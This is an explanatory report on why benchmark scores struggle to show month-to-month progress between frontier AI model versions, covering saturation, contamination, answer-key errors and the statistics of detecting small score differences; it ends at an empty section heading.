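# Measuring month-to-month progress in frontier AI models when benchmarks saturate or mislead

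## What is compared when a new model version appears

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. In late 2026 these include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini models. Their developers often replace them with a new model version, which is a released or internal model that follows an earlier one from the same developer. Measuring AI progress largely means comparing these versions, either by setting them the same tasks or by examining their training records. Some versions never reach the public. Anthropic published charts of its own progress on 4 December 2026, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 picked out three internal models on them, from August, September and November, none of which the company had released (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

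### Where a gain can come from

A developer trains a frontier model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes that this second stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

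A model can improve considerably while its pretraining results barely change. The Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates some of Kaplan's figures for three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. Their pretraining results are nearly equal, but they score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's combined index of capability. Kaplan cites them as an example of progress through reinforcement learning that can't be seen in pretraining results.

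Using more computation per answer can also raise scores, without any new training. Current models reason at length before they reply, and users can control how long with an effort setting. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, ran Claude Opus 5.5 at different settings for its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests. The model scored 35 at low effort and 58 at the maximum, while the cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04.

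The last source is the harness, the software around a model during a test: its prompts, tools, time limits and retries. For example, a model that can run code can check its own arithmetic, while one whose connection times out halfway through a long problem gets no credit for the half it solved. For Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the testers used a new Google feature that pauses a long response and resumes it in a follow-up call, so the model could keep reasoning without timing out. For coding, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) scores a model and a harness as a pair. Gemini 4 Carbon in Google's Antigravity tool scored 59, and Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code scored 62, but these scores don't show how much of the three-point difference comes from the model and how much from the harness.

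A single release can combine all four, and the mix affects how readers should interpret the score. Users can often put a better harness around the old model too, while extra computation makes each question cost more to answer.

### Tests, scores and suites

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) likens it to a standardised test. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right.

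Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close copies in a model's training data or in what it can look up during the test. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 chemistry questions correctly, but 20 of the 100 were in its training data with their answers, and it got all 20 right from memory. It got 50 of the other 80 right, or 62.5%, which is the better estimate of its chemistry. If the next version knows no more chemistry but has seen 40 of the questions, it will score about 77, and the developer will seem to have made seven points of progress. A held-out set, which is data the developer keeps out of training and saves for testing, guards against this. On 100 held-out questions of the same difficulty, both versions would score about 62.

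No single subject represents general ability, so developers and evaluators run each version through a collection of tests called an evaluation suite. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes one such suite, the Intelligence Index, which has nine tests. In the table, "private" means the public cannot see the test set or its answers.

| Test | What the model has to do | Tasks | Runs of each | Weight | Private |
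|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Complete long office projects and produce files | 91 | 1 | 15% | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | Automate work in business software | 657 | 1 | 5% | Yes |
| GDP.pdf | Answer questions from long documents | 100 | 5 | 5% | No |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Change code in real open-source projects | 132 | 3 | 15% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks at a command line | 66 | 3 | 10% | No |
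| Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out scientific research at a command line | 70 | 3 | 15% | No |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 40 | 5 | 10% | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions, or admit to not knowing | 3,000 | 1 | 15% | Yes |
| HLE-Diamond | Answer expert questions | 1,000 | 1 | 10% | No |

Some of these sets are so small that a few tasks can noticeably change the total. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks and makes up 15% of the index, so each task is worth about a fifth of a point. A version that solves five more of them than its predecessor, and otherwise scores the same, gains about one point.

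Good tests are also hard to find. Nathan Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that the field has a much clearer idea of how to raise scores, though doing so is expensive, than of how to build meaningful benchmarks at the frontier.

### Three questions in one

People who ask how good a new version is may want to know how capable it is, whether it is better than the last one, or whether the rate of improvement is changing. The first answer is a level, the second is a difference between two levels, and the third is a difference between two such differences. With each step, the quantity being measured gets smaller and its error gets larger.

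Suppose a developer releases versions A, B and C of a model a month apart, and they score 50, 52 and 55. Each score has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of one point, and the errors are independent.

- The level of A is 50, with an error of 1.
- The gain from A to B is 2, with an error of √(1 + 1), or about 1.4, because both scores contribute their chance errors.
- The change in the gain is (C − B) − (B − A), which is C − 2B + A. It comes to 1, with an error of √(1 + 4 + 1), or about 2.4. The middle score enters twice, and doubling an error quadruples its share under the root.

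So a test that measures A's score fairly precisely can give only weak evidence that B is better, and it is useless for deciding whether progress sped up. The error in each score would have to fall to about 0.7 points for the two-point gain to be twice its own error, and to 0.2 points for the one-point speed-up to meet the same standard.

METR, an independent evaluator, made the most thorough recent attempt at the third question, using far more data than three scores. It examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026 and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval around that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also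 warns that much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. If a comparison over periods of a year or more is this uncertain, one between October and November will be much more so.

### Four Google models in seven weeks

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, Gemini 4 Hydrogen on 12 November and Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, at intervals of 28, 15 and 6 days. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented Hydrogen as a fast, cost-efficient model for everyday work, and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the last of the four. Earlier in the year, Google had taken more than twice as long to release four of its smaller models, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). OpenAI also moved quickly in September, replacing GPT-6 Sol with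 GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days.

A newer model is not always a successor, though. According to Gizchina's *Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen Launches with Faster AI and Smarter Search* (2026), the Gemini 4 models have different roles, and Hydrogen puts speed ahead of deep reasoning, so asking whether it improved on Carbon makes little sense. Leaving Hydrogen out gives two comparisons, Argon with Carbon after 28 days and Carbon with Neon after 21.

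Even these are hard to read from the published scores, because the index also changed. On 4 September Artificial Analysis (2026) revised it ahead of schedule to keep up with the frontier, and dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test that had saturated (the best models scored too near the ceiling to tell apart). The company introduced a larger revision on 27 October, the day before Carbon appeared. Argon had scored 53 at its launch but scored 50 on the new index, where Carbon started at 59. Subtracting one launch score from the other gives a gain of six points, but the gain on the new index was nine.

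Neon's gain was much smaller. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports a score of 61, one point ahead of Carbon, at an effort setting called "xhigh", which Carbon's published scores do not include. At "high", which both models share, Neon only matched Carbon, so the one-point gain looks like a result of extra computation per answer. Extra effort did not always help. On GDP.pdf, Neon scored 33.4% at high and 28.0% at xhigh.

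The coding scores could also mislead in the other direction, by hiding progress. Carbon scored 59 on the company's Coding Agent Index in October, and Neon scored 59 in November. But by November Carbon's score had fallen to 55, and that of Claude Opus 5.5 had fallen from 62 to 58. Two models from different developers are unlikely to have become worse by the same four points, so the index probably changed. Neon led Carbon by three points when both were measured on the same day.

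### Who needs the answer

The developer is the first to need a comparison, long before any release. During training it saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and has to decide which to develop further. It can run every candidate on the same questions in the same harness, as often as its budget allows. It can also use measures that outsiders cannot obtain, such as pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Precision is most valuable at this stage because neighbouring checkpoints may differ less than released versions do.

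A customer deciding whether to switch mostly needs to know whether the new version does their own work better, which an average over nine tests cannot settle. Price and speed may also matter more to them than a point on a general index. In Artificial Analysis' tests, Neon cost $6.44 per task against $7.76 for Carbon at standard prices, and took about 21 minutes instead of 36. Carbon's nine-point advantage over Argon was less clear-cut than it suggests, since the hallucination rate (how often a model guesses wrongly when it should admit that it does not know) rose from 4% to 11%. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网, in *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), reported developers' complaints that Carbon was also two to four times slower. Paying users had received Argon only two weeks earlier, and one commented that Google should have skipped it. They could not yet switch to Carbon, because Google first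 opened it to a small group of organisations.

Evaluators and governments need to know what a comparison between model versions measures when a safety rule depends on it. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Under such a rule, a small measurement error can decide whether a laboratory may proceed. A rule about the speed of progress would be even more sensitive to error, because it would compare one difference between models with another. Companies hold much of the evidence for either kind of rule, so Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures for the public and governments,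 including the share of AI research that AI performs. Outside testing remains possible, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026), reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

### A month's movement against the error

For all these users, a measure can support a claim about a single month only if its expected monthly movement is larger than its error. The expected movement has to be averaged over a longer period because progress comes in steps. On a common index, Google's models gained roughly ten points in those seven weeks, or about six a month, but nine of the ten came with Carbon. The error has to include chance variation in both scores and any shift caused by a different effort setting, a different harness or a revised test.

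If a measure rises by *m* points in a typical month, and the difference between two versions has a standard error of *e* points, the expected gain reaches twice its standard error when the versions are 2*e*/*m* months apart. With a standard error of 1.4 points, that gap is about six weeks for a measure that rises two points a month and nearly six months for one that rises half a point.

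## Why a benchmark stops separating the best models

A benchmark score has a maximum, so the best models' monthly gains shrink as they approach it. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) fitted a trend to 14 results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source software that models must resolve by changing the code. The odds of resolving an issue (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) grew about 5.8-fold a year, or roughly 16% a month. At that rate, one month adds 3.7 percentage points to a score of 50%, 2.2 points to a score of 80%, and 0.4 points, or two issues, to a score of 97%.

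Chance error also shrinks near the ceiling, but more slowly than the monthly gain in score. On 500 tasks, the standard error of a single score is about 2.2 points at 50% and 0.8 at 97%. A month's progress is therefore about 1.6 times the standard error at 50% but only half of it at 97%, even though the odds of solving a task grow at the same rate.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose through that range quickly. Kaliaperumal's series starts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 49% in October 2024. Claude Opus 4 reached 72.5% in May 2025, and in July 2026 four models from three developers scored between 93.4% and 97.0%, with Claude Opus 5 highest. Kaliaperumal estimates that GLUE, a language-understanding test from 2018, separated good models for about two years, and that MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, did so for about four. SWE-bench Verified seems likely to last about two years.

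### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the differences between the best models are within statistical error and those models are close to the highest score achievable in practice. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls it stagnation. The definition leaves out human performance because good human baselines are often missing and two models can both beat people and still differ from each other.

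The distinction matters because stagnation can end. In slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as a benchmark where models' scores clustered below the ceiling until a new kind of model scored clearly higher.

SWE-bench Verified is a more recent example. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, collected scores up to March 2026 and found the top five models within 1.3 points of each other, at around 80%. Amin took this as a sign that the benchmark was nearly saturated. In July the best score was 97%. Some of that rise may come from a change of harness, since Amin relied mostly on developers' own figures and the July scores came from an independent tester, but 80% was clearly not the highest score possible. The five models also differed in ability, as their scores on GPQA Diamond, the science test that Artificial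 Analysis later dropped, spanned 9.1 points.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues express the first condition as a number between 0 and 1. They compare the gap between the best score on a benchmark's leaderboard, *s*₁, and the fifth-best, *s*₅, with the error they expect in that gap.

For a score *s*, written as a fraction, on a test of *n* questions, the usual standard error is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). The index replaces *n* with a smaller "effective" size, *n* to the power α, where α is 0.5 by default. A test of 500 questions then counts as one of about 22. The standard error of the gap is

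SE = √([*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)] / *n*^α)

*R* is the gap divided by this error, (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE, and the index is *S* = exp(−*R*²). The index is 1 when the five models tie and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. The study classes saturation as high from 0.7, very high from 0.9, and low or very low below 0.3.

Suppose the best model scores 96% on a 500-question test and the fifth-best scores 93%. The sum in the square brackets is 0.0384 + 0.0651, or 0.1035. With α at 0.5, the 500 questions count as only 22.4, so the error of the gap is √(0.1035/22.4), or 6.8 points. The three-point gap is 0.44 times that error, so *R* is 0.44 and *S* is exp(−0.19), about 0.82. With α at 1, all 500 questions count and the error drops to 1.4 points, which raises *R* to 2.09 and lowers *S* to about 0.01.

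The same five scores can make a benchmark count as highly saturated or hardly saturated, depending on a setting the analyst chooses. An ordinary significance test, which counts every question, would barely separate the two models, because 2.09 is above the usual threshold of 1.96. With α at 0.5, the fifth-best model would have to score as low as about 77% for the gap to pass that threshold.

Akhtar and colleagues defend their choice of α = 0.5 on practical grounds. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. If every question counted in full (α = 1), the largest tests would have tiny errors and would look unsaturated even when the top models' scores were very close. Setting α to 0 would ignore test size altogether, so they settled on the midpoint. Moving α from 0.5 to 1 left the ranking of benchmarks mostly intact, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only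 18.3% of the benchmarks kept the same label. Most of the others moved to a neighbouring label.

That argument is a reasonable defence of the ranking, but a weak defence of any count of saturated benchmarks. Using α = 1 with the same labels would not fix the count. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the top five scores range from 98.2% to 99.2% and the index is 0.92. With α = 1, the index would be 0.14, which the study labels low, even though the gap is only 1.4 times its error and an ordinary statistical test could not separate the models.

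The index also leaves out the second condition. It uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so it does not distinguish saturation from stagnation. LiveBench, a general test that its makers refresh regularly, has an index of 0.99 even though its best models score only about 79%. Anyone using the index also needs to check the scores.

### Sixty benchmarks, six hypotheses

To find out what makes a benchmark saturate, Akhtar and colleagues collected benchmarks from 61 model reports by major developers and from highly cited papers. They kept the text-only tests with clear scoring and usable leaderboards, which left 60 benchmarks between 1 and 114 months old. Twenty-three researchers annotated the benchmarks, and a second person reviewed each annotation. The study covers 14 properties, such as age, size, answer format and who wrote the questions.

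By the default index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. The authors then tested six common beliefs about why benchmarks saturate.

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Public benchmarks saturate faster than private ones | No meaningful difference between 56 public and 4 private benchmarks |
| English-only benchmarks saturate faster than multilingual ones | More English-only benchmarks were saturated, but they were also older (48.9 months on average, against 32.9) |
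| Human-written benchmarks last longer than synthetic ones | Partial support: expert-written benchmarks were less saturated at similar ages, while synthetic ones were too new to judge |
| Multiple-choice and similar formats saturate faster than free-form answers | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more widely used benchmarks saturate faster | Saturation rose with age, from 42.9% of those under two years old to 54.5% of those over five, but the trend was not statistically significant; citations had no significant effect after allowing for age |
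| Benchmarks built from templates saturate faster | No significant difference |

In a statistical model that included all the properties, age and test size had the most consistent effects. The effect of size is partly built in, because *n* appears in the formula and a bigger test gets a lower index from the same scores. The effect of age is harder to interpret, because the study cannot separate two possible explanations. Developers have had longer to optimise for old benchmarks, as the study suggests, but people also wrote those benchmarks to challenge much weaker models.

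In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) reused the data and added seven writing benchmarks. All but one of these were highly saturated, though most had top scores well below the maximum. Majumdar argues that no model can get full marks because good writing depends partly on the reader's taste, which no prompt can fully specify. The top scores could also cluster because of how they are measured. Writing tests usually rely on judges, and Akhtar and colleagues warn that their error formula does not suit judged scores. Akhtar and Reuel have so far only proposed an index that would monitor saturation continuously.

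### Do private test sets last longer?

The most surprising result in the table is the first, that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones. If models reached the ceiling by memorising published answers, hiding the questions should delay saturation. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that benchmark designers should not rely on secrecy alone, and the slides list as a myth the idea that private sets protect against saturation.

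Keeping a test secret prevents a model from learning its exact answers, but developers can still train on the same kind of question, and models can become more capable. Scores also leak information about the hidden questions, so a developer who submits many variants of a model and keeps whichever scores best is gradually fitting those questions without seeing them. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), developers had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private ARC-AGI tasks by 2024, and the organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

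But "myth" is far too strong a word for evidence from four private benchmarks. If secrecy halved the risk of saturation, we would expect about one of the four to be saturated instead of two, and a difference of one benchmark could easily be chance. Private sets could still last much longer, but the study gives good reason not to assume that they do.

A developer may also have access to a benchmark's "private" questions. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI, and has exclusive access to part of it. In the original version of Tier 4, the hardest level, OpenAI had the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 private questions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. An unfair advantage would have produced the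 opposite pattern, and the difference was not statistically significant.

A private test set may be worth having even if it saturates as fast as a public one. Models could not have memorised its answers, so top scores on it are better evidence of real ability.

### Fourteen months on FrontierMath

Tier 4 went from nearly impossible to nearly finished in fourteen months. Its problems are research-level mathematics, and some can take an expert weeks to solve. The best score at its launch and the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra come from *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), by the technology site QbitAI. The scores in between come from Epoch.

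| Date | Model | Score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | About 5% | 1 |
| Later in 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 1 |
| First half of 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 2 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 2 |

The average gain was 6.6 points a month, which is very fast for a benchmark, but Tier 4 was never precise enough for monthly comparisons. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 19%, plus or minus 6, so the average monthly gain was about as large as the error in one score. When GPT-5 Pro set its record, it led Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by one problem, a difference that Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes as not statistically significant.

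GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems in the revised Tier 4, a score of 97.6%, so even a much better successor could solve only one more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which rounds the score to 98%, calls the benchmark saturated.

### Wrong answer keys

Part of the jump between GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 came from Epoch correcting the test. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human checking raised the figure, and the new version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4.

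If the answer key is wrong on a tenth of the questions, a model that answers everything correctly scores 90%. On those questions, a strong model's correct answer and a weak model's wrong one both get zero, so the questions don't help separate the two models. In the original Tier 4, 19 of the 50 problems needed correction or removal. If correct answers to all 19 would have been marked wrong, the maximum score was 62%, and Claude Fable 5 could not have scored 88%.

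The effect varied from problem to problem. In January 2026 Epoch found that its grading software had been rejecting correct answers to one Tier 4 problem, and credited five GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 configurations with solving it. A second Tier 4 problem had an error in the question. Epoch gave the corrected version to every model that had scored above 10%, and only two solved it. Several models correctly solved one of the public sample problems as written, but their answers did not match the key because the question contained a mistake.

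Errors like these can be mistaken for a limit on what models can do. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* based its estimate on many repeated attempts by models of GPT-5's generation. In 32 runs, GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had solved, which suggested that further attempts would add little. But the later audit left only 57% of the original problems in Tiers 1–3 unchanged, so faulty problems probably explain some of that apparent limit. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected set.

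Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models ranked in a similar order on the new version, but all scored higher. A flawed answer key can therefore leave the ranking roughly right while badly understating how capable the models are and how close the test is to saturation.

FrontierMath is one of many benchmarks with errors. In SWE-bench Verified, for instance, some automatic tests reject correct solutions. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems, including wrong answers, contamination and ambiguous questions, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied. Those 40 were more often saturated than the rest, but they were also about 20 months older on average.

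### When the models have learned the task

Akhtar and colleagues call saturation a neutral phenomenon. In their view, if a benchmark is a valid test of a clearly defined ability, the best models may converge near the ceiling because they have mastered that ability.

Tier 4 looks like such a case. Epoch had recently checked the answers, most of the problems were unpublished, and OpenAI says Astra had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. But Tier 4 measures mastery only of problems with answers that software can check, while much of a mathematician's work is finding proofs and deciding which questions are worth asking.

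A developer can still run a mastered benchmark to check that nothing has broken in the next version, even though it can't show that the new version is better. If a successor to Astra solved only 30 of the 41 problems, that would be worth investigating.

### Starting again

To measure further progress, evaluators need a harder test, but its scores can't be compared directly with scores on the old one. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the old Tier 4 and Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the new one, but the difference doesn't measure progress because the problems changed too. The same effect, on a smaller scale, lowered Gemini 4 Argon's score by three points when Artificial Analysis revised its index.

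Evaluators can compare old and new models by running the old ones on the new test, but this costs money and developers may have withdrawn them. Evaluators often rerun only some models. In November 2025, Epoch found that models were increasingly reaching the token limit on FrontierMath, so it raised the limit tenfold and reran a selection of recent, high-performing models. The other models' scores still came from runs under the lower limit. Statistical methods can link old and new benchmarks if enough models have been run on both.

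Akhtar and colleagues advise designers to decide in advance when they will revise or retire a benchmark. They also recommend larger tests and regular updates, though LiveBench's index of 0.99 suggests that updates alone are not enough.

Epoch's newest mathematics test shows the difficulty of replacing a benchmark. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 problems from a public collection of questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. No one has to know the answers beforehand, so there is no risk of a wrong answer key. But the test is expensive, because each model gets up to $300 per problem, or $20,400 for the full set.

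Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models, and GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, a score of 3%. A month of ordinary progress might not change a score that low, and without earlier results we can't know how much change to expect.

The problems were also public, so anyone could work on them. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 proofs. According to Epoch AI, these solved many of the problems in the new benchmark. Epoch warns that published solutions may end up in later models' training data.

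## How small a difference between two versions a test can detect

Even an unsaturated test may fail to show that a new version is better. Its questions are a small sample of those the evaluator could have asked, and a model may answer the same question differently when asked again. Evaluators can reduce both chance errors by asking more questions and repeating the test. Neither step corrects for a difference in set-up, such as one version having more memory or a better harness, because that advantage is present in every run.

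### From one score to a difference

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, set out the statistical method that later work has extended. The method treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool, so the standard error depends on which questions are drawn.

Suppose a model has probability *p* of answering a randomly drawn question correctly. It scores 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so the average squared distance from the mean, called the variance, is

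*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

Averaging over *n* independent questions divides the variance by *n*. The standard error is the square root of the result, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If two versions answer separate samples of questions, the variances of their average scores add, so the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²).

If both versions answer the same questions, the evaluator can detect a smaller difference by comparing them question by question. Each question counts +1 if only the new version gets it right, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 if both get it right or both get it wrong. If exactly one version is right on a fraction *d* of the questions, and the new version's accuracy is higher by δ, the variance per question is *d* − δ².

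Pairing the two versions' results question by question helps more when the versions disagree on fewer questions. If each version scored 90% and their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on 18% of questions (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and pairing would not help. Successive versions of a model usually get many of the same questions wrong, so they disagree less.

### A one-point gain near 90%

To plan a test, an evaluator chooses a false-alarm rate, usually 5%, and a power, which is the chance of detecting a real gain of a given size. With 80% power, the gain has to be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to count as significant, plus 0.84 so that bad luck hides it only one time in five. If *V* is the variance of the difference per question, the number of questions needed is

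*n* = 2.8² × *V*/δ²

Suppose the old version would score 89.5% on the whole pool of questions and the new one 90.5%, so δ is 0.01.

- On separate samples, *V* is 0.895 × 0.105 + 0.905 × 0.095, or 0.18. Each version needs about 14,000 questions.
- On the same questions, suppose they disagree on 5%: the new version alone is right on 3% and the old one alone on 2%. *V* is 0.05 − 0.0001, or 0.0499, and about 3,900 questions are enough.

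It is optimistic to assume that two versions disagree on only 5% of questions. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on most tests, the paired standard error of the difference between two models' scores is about as large as the standard error of a single score. For models scoring near 90%, that implies disagreement on roughly 9% of questions, so detecting a one-point gain would take about 7,000 questions.

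Few benchmarks are that large. The table gives the smallest gain that each could detect with 80% power if the scores were near 90%.

| Benchmark | Questions | Separate samples | Same questions, 5% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 8.4 points | 4.4 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 5.3 points | 2.8 points |
| SWE-bench Pro, public set | 731 | 4.4 points | 2.3 points |
| MATH | 5,000 | 1.7 points | 0.9 points |

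Only MATH, a set of mathematics problems, could detect a one-point gain. SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding test described in CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, could not. Neither could any of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, because even the largest has too few questions, at 3,000.

By Wang's rule, one run of each version on SWE-bench Verified could reliably detect a gain of about 6.3 points when scores are around 50%, and 5.0 points when they are around 80%. At Kaliaperumal's monthly gains of 3.7 and 2.2 points for those scores, the versions would have to be nearly two months apart at 50% and about two and a half months apart at 80% for the test to detect the difference.

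When scores are closer to 100%, counting tasks is enough to test a difference. In September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% in the same harness, a gap of three tasks. The evidence for Claude is strongest if it solved three tasks that DeepSeek's model missed and missed none that DeepSeek's model solved. But if two equally good models disagreed on three tasks, one of them would solve all three a quarter of the time. To pass the usual 5% significance threshold, a model needs to lead by at least six tasks, or 1.2 percentage points.

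### Questions that come in groups

These formulas assume independent questions, but many benchmarks contain groups of related questions. MGSM's 2,500 questions, for example, are 250 mathematics problems in several languages, and a model that can't solve a problem in English will probably fail it in Swahili too. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error of an Anthropic model's score rose from 0.86 points to 1.62. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the same correction tripled the standard error, so the test is only about as informative as 1,000 independent questions.

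Repeated attempts at the same task also form a group. *Terminal-Bench leaderboard rankings* found that treating all 52,104 attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0 as independent made the intervals half as wide as they should be, because the benchmark has only 89 tasks. After accounting for the grouping, it found that 24 of the 25 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable.

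Readers of a leaderboard also compare many models at once. Ten equally good models make 45 pairs, and at a 5% threshold about two of those pairs will seem to differ by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's method to any number of models and corrects for the number of comparisons. A developer who picks the best of many variants needs a similar correction.

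### The same model, run again

Language models choose each token (a word or part of one) partly at random, and an early choice can change everything that follows. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two attempts by one model at the same coding task. The first 93 tokens were identical. In one attempt, the model then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

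One study ran three models on SWE-bench Verified in two harnesses at two temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses tokens), with ten runs of each combination. Within a combination, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, even though nothing changed between runs. The typical standard deviation was 1.5 points. With that much variation, a developer needs nine runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gain, and 36 for a one-point gain.

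Setting the temperature to zero did not make the runs identical, because rounding and the way servers batch requests still vary. It also changed what the test measured. One model's average score in one harness fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller had advised against the practice for similar reasons, and recommends averaging several answers to each question instead.

Repeated runs on the same 500 tasks can show that a version is better at those tasks, but to conclude that it is better at coding, an evaluator also has to allow for the choice of tasks. Wang measured the error from both sources and found that randomness in the answers is usually larger than the error from the choice of tasks, which makes it worthwhile to average over repeated runs. Averaging removes the luck in the models' answers, while pairing, which compares the models question by question, removes the difficulty they share. On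 HumanEval, a test of 164 programming questions, two typical models had to differ by 11 points to be significantly different. Pairing or averaging alone lowered this to 8 points, because each leaves the other error in place, and using both lowered it to between 2 and 4.

Averaging several answers per task helps developers most when they compare closely related models. For two models trained from the same checkpoint, Wang found that the error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the error from randomness in the models' answers. Averaging 36 answers per task would cut the total error to about a quarter of what it is with one answer per task.

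### Choosing tests by signal and noise

A precise test is useless for comparing models if they all score the same on it. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares a test's signal with its noise. Signal is the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of models, divided by the group's average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few training checkpoints, divided by the average of those scores.

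They tested the ratio on small models trained on 25 datasets. A useful benchmark should rank the datasets in the same order for small models as for larger ones, so that developers can choose training data by training only small models. The ratio of signal to noise predicted which benchmarks did this well, with a correlation of 0.79, but neither signal nor noise alone did. Some subsets with fewer than half the original questions had a higher ratio and gave more reliable decisions than the full benchmark.

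For monthly comparisons, the expected monthly gain should replace the spread across 25 datasets in the ratio, because that spread can be far larger than the gain between two neighbouring versions. The noise term also leaves out the error from the choice of questions.

### Memory and processors

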